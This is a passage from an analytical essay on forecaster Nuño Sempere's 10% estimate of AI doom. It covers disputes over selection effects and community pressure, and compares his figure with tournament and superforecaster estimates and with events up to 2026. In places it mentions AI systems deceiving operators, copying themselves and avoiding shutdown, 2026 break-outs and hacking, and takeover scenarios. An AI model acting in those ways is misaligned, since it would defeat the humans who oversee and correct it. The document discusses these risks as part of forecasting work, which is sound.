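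Commenters read some of these incentives differently. One thought academics have an incentive to find alarming problems that call for more research, and cited the ethics of self-driving cars, which has occupied philosophers without mattering much in practice. The same commenter thought people should take more reassurance from engineers at companies like Google, who understand AI software well and mostly aren't worried. On Bensinger's account, those engineers have the most to gain from being unworried. Incentives can make anyone's testimony less useful, but we can't tell from them which side is right.

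Bensinger's most serious complaint was that Sempere risked making himself impossible to persuade. If a pessimist gives many arguments for doom and few for hope, the listener suspects them of hiding something, but if they give equal numbers of both, the listener concludes that they can't really think doom is likely.

Sempere denied accusing anyone of hiding evidence. Medieval theologians produced many proofs of God without conspiring, and the problem could likewise lie in what a community collectively produces. A LessWrong user, 1a3orn, made a similar point in an exchange quoted by Noosphere89. If a belief system starts with an implausible claim, the people most likely to refute its later claims leave early, which can help the system survive regardless of what its members intend. 1a3orn compared this to email scams whose obvious lies drive away everyone except the most gullible.

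Sempere also said that strong evidence, such as experiments or proofs, could still persuade him. Another commenter asked about strongly held beliefs such as Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, and Sempere answered that community dynamics hardly matter when experiments have confirmed a theory so thoroughly. A third pointed out that nobody can run that kind of experiment on human extinction. Sempere replied that no one has tested whether nuclear war would cause widespread annihilation either, but people know the bombs work and can see how annihilation would follow. The commenter responded that Hiroshima had already made the danger plain.

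That exchange suggests a practical way out of Bensinger's trap. A listener who distrusts the arguments can still look for parts of the case they can check without relying on the people who make it. Tests can show whether an AI system deceives its operators, much as Hiroshima showed what an atomic bomb does to a city. But whether such a system could defeat everyone who tried to stop it can still only be argued about, so the selection effect fully applies to that question.

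### Pressure on the people themselves

Sempere's third main reason for doubt is the community's social life. He noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety researchers live, often come to think AI risk is higher. He suspects that the views of leaders there give newcomers a social incentive to be persuaded. He also says that cutting people off from their normal surroundings makes them more likely to accept unusual beliefs in general, including false ones.

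He doesn't say how many people changed their minds, so this is an observation about his own circle. It also has other explanations, since people who move to be near AI researchers are probably already inclined to worry, and once there they hear more arguments and see more of the technology. Comparing them with people who studied the same arguments for as long elsewhere would help separate learning from pressure, but nobody in the discussion had such a comparison.

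Bensinger thought the wider culture puts more pressure on people in the other direction. He said the idea of AI killing everyone sounded like science fiction to him too, and that having friends to discuss it with helped him weigh it properly. A commenter replied that the community's pressure could be concentrated on AI, and that its members might have learned to resist pressure from ordinary society but not from their friends.

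Sempere feels most strongly about ESPR, the European Summer Program on Rationality, a camp for young people that he had taken part in. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit known for its workshops on clearer thinking, organized it up to 2019. He was disturbed by how much the camp isolated participants from their normal lives, which he thinks made them more receptive to strange ideas, true or not. He also thinks some people around CFAR would go to great lengths to convince others that AI was important.

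He supports this with a Facebook comment by a CFAR cofounder who had left the organization. The cofounder wrote that CFAR "always fetishized the end of the world", and that its workshops had a usually hidden aim of frightening people about AI risk and perhaps recruiting them for work like MIRI's. The cofounder also wrote that CFAR treated participants like children and arranged its lectures so that participants wouldn't notice or object. The cofounder thought CFAR became more honest in 2016, when it openly made existential risk its purpose.

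This is one former leader's account, and others remember CFAR differently. Bensinger had attended two workshops, a decent one in 2013 and an excellent one in 2018, and neither had seemed dishonest. He had also heard conflicting stories, and thought things could realistically go wrong in the way the cofounder described. A commenter who had found CFAR useful blamed some of its failings on amateurish management, and remembered a faction that wanted it to push AI much harder. Leah, who worked there for a year as an instructor, described her job as teaching "defensive driving for your brain" and said that some colleagues had joined to reduce existential risk but she had not.

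Sempere added a correction after publishing, saying an ESPR instructor had told him that the camp separated from CFAR after 2019 and had been trying to fix the problems he described. He thought that this mattered for ESPR's reputation but that it did not change his main argument. He also said he had little experience of other groups that try to persuade people, such as 80,000 Hours, and did not think they had gone wrong as CFAR had.

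Years later, another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, retold the story more harshly, saying that according to one person involved, the camp was even worse than CFAR. Sempere called this "a few shades more alarming" than his essay and thought the cofounder had been describing people who deceived themselves. Bouchard replied that the cofounder had said the hidden aim was "usually" conscious, and that Sempere himself had called the camp more dysfunctional than CFAR. Bouchard was right about the cofounder's wording, but Sempere had written "at times a bit more dysfunctional", and Bouchard left out those qualifications.

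One commenter gave a better-documented example of pressure. 80,000 Hours had invited them to comment on an article about careers in software, which said that many experts "now" thought current methods could produce AI that would transform the world. The commenter objected that "now" implied the number was growing and that the article gave no evidence of this. Someone senior at Anthropic replied that the number was growing and that such an important point shouldn't be lost because it was hard to measure, so the wording stayed.

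The article's writer replied in the same discussion that he had also talked to several other people in the field about how opinion had changed. He admitted that his contacts might be biased toward early dates for advanced AI and that he should have added a footnote. The commenter had thought all along that the claim was probably true. Still, people choosing careers were given a claim based on the word of those who already believed it, and they had no way of knowing that from the article.

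### Readers who had already discounted

Some people had allowed for all this before Sempere wrote. The 80,000 Hours staff member whose estimate was around 5% for this century found the pessimists' arguments fairly persuasive, but chose to "defer at a discount" because of worries like Sempere's. Such a reader has little reason to go lower after reading his essay, since a second discount would count the same bias twice.

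The staff member also warned that if moderate readers routinely discount the pessimists' estimates, the pessimists have a reason to exaggerate. If listeners halve every figure they hear, someone who wants them to believe 40% must say 80%, and listeners can no longer tell that person from someone who really means 80%. Another commenter agreed that this incentive could exist but saw no sign of anyone acting on it.

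In another reply, a commenter questioned the 5% itself, arguing that the uncertainties are so large that reasonable estimates should range from 1 in 20 to 1 in a million, yet hardly anyone says 0.1%. Perhaps people say 5% when they mean "can't rule it out". That could be true of those who chose the number because it sounds cautious, but others have reached it by working on the problem. One commenter recommended the alignment researcher Quintin Pope, who had thought about the subject in depth and put the probability of doom at 5%. His low estimate after that much thought is also a counterexample to a strict version of Trammell's filter.

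Another reader thought a 5% chance of doom was a stronger claim than it sounds. If doom includes losing most of humanity's potential, the reader argued, then giving it 5% is nearly the same as claiming a 95% chance that AI will solve the world's major problems. That doesn't follow for an estimate with a deadline, because people could reach 2070 with most of those problems unsolved and still be able to solve them later.

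## Comparing the estimate with forecasters' numbers and with events since

Two estimates of p(doom) can be compared only if they cover the same event, deadline and conditions. Even people who collect the estimates can mix them up. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. The median domain expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. In a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, recalled the AI figures as 6% and 1%. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential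 Risks”* gives those numbers as the medians for extinction from any cause.

Three groups made estimates within a few months of Sempere's essay, including his own, Samotsvety, which published its figures in September 2022. In May 2023, superforecasters working with the forecasting company Good Judgment finished rating Carlsmith's six premises, and Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. That spring, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people skeptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it.

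| Forecasters | Event | Deadline | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere | "Doom", not defined further | Probably 2070 | None | 10% |
| Samotsvety, all 11 members surveyed | Any existential catastrophe from AI | None | AGI by 2070 | 38% |
| Samotsvety, 5 less involved in effective altruism | Any existential catastrophe from AI | None | AGI by 2070 | 23% |
| Samotsvety, all 11 | Takeover by misaligned AI | 2100 | No other catastrophe first | 25% |
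| XPT experts | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None | 3% |
| XPT superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| Good Judgment superforecasters | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | None | 1% |
| Good Judgment superforecasters | Existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI | 2200 | AGI by 2070 | 6% |
| Concerned group, end of project | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | None | 20% |
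| Skeptical group, end of project | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | None | 0.12% |

### Sempere and his colleagues

Sempere's figures imply a 25% risk once the technology exists, though he never published that number. It is close to the 23% from the five Samotsvety members who had not been highly engaged effective altruists before they joined. The combined estimate from all eleven members was 38%. Individual answers ranged from 4% to 98%, and the group dropped the highest and lowest before averaging the odds. Sempere was one of the forecasters, so these figures are not fully independent of his.

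Comparing these estimates with Sempere's 10% requires the group's probability of AGI by 2070. The group gave 32% for the next twenty years and 73% by 2100, so 55% is a reasonable guess for 2070. The overall risk is then about 21% for the whole group and, with a similar guess, about 13% for the five less involved forecasters. Sempere's estimate is close to that of the five and about half that of the whole group.

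Samotsvety met again on 21 January 2023, two days before Sempere's essay appeared. Samotsvety (2023) gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, somewhat higher than before. This time AGI meant a system that could pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a well-informed human who can consult experts. The group's reasons for the rise included time spent with the newest models and more thought about how much to worry about selection effects in the arguments they were hearing. Forecasters who had considered selection effects, Sempere's second worry, with him therefore still moved their dates earlier.

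The group has an excellent record. Sempere's forum profile quotes Scott Alexander on the group's victory in the CSET-Foretell competition, where it did about twice as well as the next team on a version of the Brier score, which measures how far forecast probabilities are from what happened. But that record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within twelve months, as the group notes, and nobody has a comparable record on questions about 2070.

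### How far superforecasters disagreed

Good Judgment's superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about his first three premises. They gave 80% to the technology being feasible by 2070, 90% to strong incentives to build it and 58% to alignment being hard. They gave much lower probabilities to the rest: 25% to a trillion dollars of damage, 5% to humanity being disempowered after that, and 40% to that disempowerment being an existential catastrophe.

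The forecasters put the overall risk at 1% and the chance of the technology arriving at 80%, which implies a risk of a little over 1% once it exists. Sempere put that risk at 25%. Calling him a skeptic obscures the fact that he thought the technology half as likely to arrive as the forecasters did but about twenty times as dangerous once it existed.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response. He had read the superforecasters' written arguments and few of them moved him, he wasn't sure how far to trust their numbers on long-range questions, and he had already allowed for thoughtful people being less worried than he was. He also regarded the last premise as largely a question of ethics, on which a forecasting record gives no special authority. That seems right, but replacing their 40% for that premise with Carlsmith's 95% would raise the product of their medians only from about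 0.2% to about 0.5%. (The median of everyone's total needn't match this product.) Their 5% for disempowerment has a much larger effect on the result.

In the 2023 project, the organizers brought together two opposing groups to find out why such gaps persist. Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all domain experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work, and by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

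The two groups barely converged. The skeptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%, and many participants didn't attribute their changes to the project's arguments. Each side could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem. Learning the answer to one of the best short-term questions they found would, on average, close only about 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap.

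That question was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said the skeptics saw about a 1% chance of such a finding by 2030, but would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The break-outs and hacking of 2026 are closer to such a finding than anything in 2023, though hacking into another organization doesn't show that a model can survive on its own. These events have already changed some minds. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, one forum writer describes finding the arguments intellectually convincing for years without quite believing them, until an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

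The concerned and skeptical groups both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant areas by 2100. They disagreed about when it would go far beyond that, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. Over the next thousand years, the groups gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30% respectively, to AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being.

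The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the concerned group trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than the skeptics did. Sempere distrusts those arguments too, but he evidently remains quite worried about the risk. His estimate of 10% is half the concerned group's final figure and about eighty times the skeptics'.

The tournament's samples may also be unrepresentative. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. One commenter suggested that experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers may be unusually open to odd ideas. If so, the experts' 3% would overstate the typical view in their fields, but this wouldn't explain why the superforecasters' estimate was so low.

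### Who underestimated AI

Some of the tournament's questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities participants gave in 2022 to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Scores reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
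| Scores reached on MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Scores reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favor the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so it is safer to treat them as closer to one surprise, which favors the experts by perhaps 2 or 4 to 1.

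Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions. The experts were further off on some other questions, such as the cost of clean hydrogen in 2024. They predicted $3.50 a kilogram and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. On average, individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change.

Later short-range forecasts of AI were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median predictions for several benchmarks were about right. Forecasters expected AI to solve 40% of a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and it solved 40.7%. They expected 62% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, but the result was 82%. So forecasters can do well a year ahead, when they can already see most of the systems involved, and still do badly over longer periods.

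The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel of experts and superforecasters provides another example. In *Introducing LEAP*, published in November 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts said 30% or less. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checking programs.

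The event happening doesn't make a 60% forecast wrong. But spread evenly over the years to 2040, 60% is only about a 6% chance per year, and AI reached the milestone in little more than a year.

### Sempere's 40% in late 2026

Sempere's 40% chance of the technology by 2070 now looks low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 the median superforecaster on the panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2047 if that happens. Together these answers imply a roughly 40% chance by 2047, 23 years earlier than Sempere's date. The experts' answers imply about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

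The panel's definition requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on nearly all the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Carlsmith's premise requires less breadth but more skill, since the system must beat the best humans at some tasks that bring real power. The Riemann proof suggests AI has reached that level in at least part of mathematics. Carlsmith also requires planning and an understanding of how power would help, which a proof doesn't test.

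AI has also kept progressing faster than the panel expected. METR measures the length of software task, in hours of expert human work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. AI is also catching up with human forecasters like Sempere. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds that several models match superforecasters on its test, though Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024.

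If the technology has a 60% chance of arriving by 2070 and Sempere's estimate of the risk given its arrival is unchanged, his overall estimate becomes 15%. If its arrival by then is now nearly certain, the overall estimate is about 25%.

Someone who accepts that Sempere's dates were too late may also have a reason to raise the conditional estimate of 25%, though. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from summer 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Forecasters on both sides said that faster progress leaves less time to adapt.

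Accuracy about capabilities is much weaker evidence about the rest of the estimate. In the tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk. Good Judgment's superforecasters expected the technology to arrive and to be hard to align, but still thought people would probably stop it from taking over. No benchmark tests that belief, and the closest evidence is what institutions do when they are alarmed. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. That shows a government can act quickly, but the models had already been released and were not resisting.

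### The argument goes public

In February 2026, the organizers of a private meeting on existential risk asked attendees for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organizers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Nearly three-quarters thought AGI was at least as likely as not by 2035, so most of them presumably had little doubt that it would arrive by 2100. Their median matches the risk that Sempere's estimate implies if AGI arrives, which suggests that much of the gap between him and the typical AI safety leader comes from different views of when AGI will arrive. Only nine respondents gave 70% or more, the range he rejected, even though the survey went to people already working on the problem.

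The numbers reached a much larger audience in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. His estimate is far more alarming than Sempere's similar figure because it covers only extinction, and only up to about 2036.

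Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and to be made safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Forbes Australia reported that in November he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He gave no percentage there, and a takeover need not kill everyone, but a high risk of takeover by 2029 is hard to reconcile with Sempere's hope that early dangers will be mild enough to learn from.

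Others doubt that such estimates mean much. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer, calling them a "wild guess" and "gut feeling", although he has himself given an estimate of 10–20%. Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, also calls any estimate a wild guess and thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The same article cites the judgment in the 2026 International AI Safety Report that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

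Some experimental evidence supports Hinton's complaint. When the tournament's organizers asked members of the public for the odds of extinction ("1 in so many") rather than a percentage, the answers were about a million times lower. One of the institute's employees thought experts and superforecasters would be less affected, but nobody had tested this. If the format affects them too, it undermines the superforecasters' 0.38% and Sempere's 10% as well as the pessimists' 80%.

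### What Sempere has said since

Sempere does not appear to have published a new p(doom) since 2023, so he may no longer hold his 10% estimate. The closest later estimate from his group, Samotsvety, concerns a much smaller event. In October 2024, the group estimated the chance that each of several causes would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. The estimates were 23% for war, 22% for a natural pandemic and 10% for AI, with individual answers for AI ranging from 1% to 40%. The categories overlap, so an AI-designed germ used in a world war would count under AI, biological weapons and war.

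One forecaster showed how they reached a number at the top of that range. They gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within the decade. They put the chance of a million deaths at 70% if it arrived and 20% if it didn't, which makes a 40% chance of a million deaths overall. Much of that risk came from wars fought with AI, so the forecaster wasn't giving a 40% chance of anything like extinction.

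The forecasters also gave 21% to "the unexpected", meaning causes missing from their list. This is twice their figure for AI, and it quantifies Sempere's worry about unknown unknowns. One forecaster found it worrying that probabilities stop working properly when the categories are wrong.

Sempere (2025) was still suspicious of people's motives for believing in particular dangers, writing on Bluesky that some people badly want certain AI threat models to be right and "bend evidence to fit their notions". He gave no names or examples. In another post that year, he found it "very unclear" how humans could avoid eventually becoming obsolete.

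Sempere didn't necessarily regard loss of control as a disaster. After a conversation about it, he remarked that "Paraguay does not rule the world, and yet it does fine". The comparison has an obvious weakness, because Paraguay shares the world with other humans, who need roughly the same things to live and have reasons to trade with it. But it bears on what people count as doom. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and some of the safety leaders surveyed in 2026 also said that it need not make the future bad. For anyone who agrees with them, it matters how much of a 25% estimate is for extinction and how much is for a world in which people live well but no longer decide what happens.
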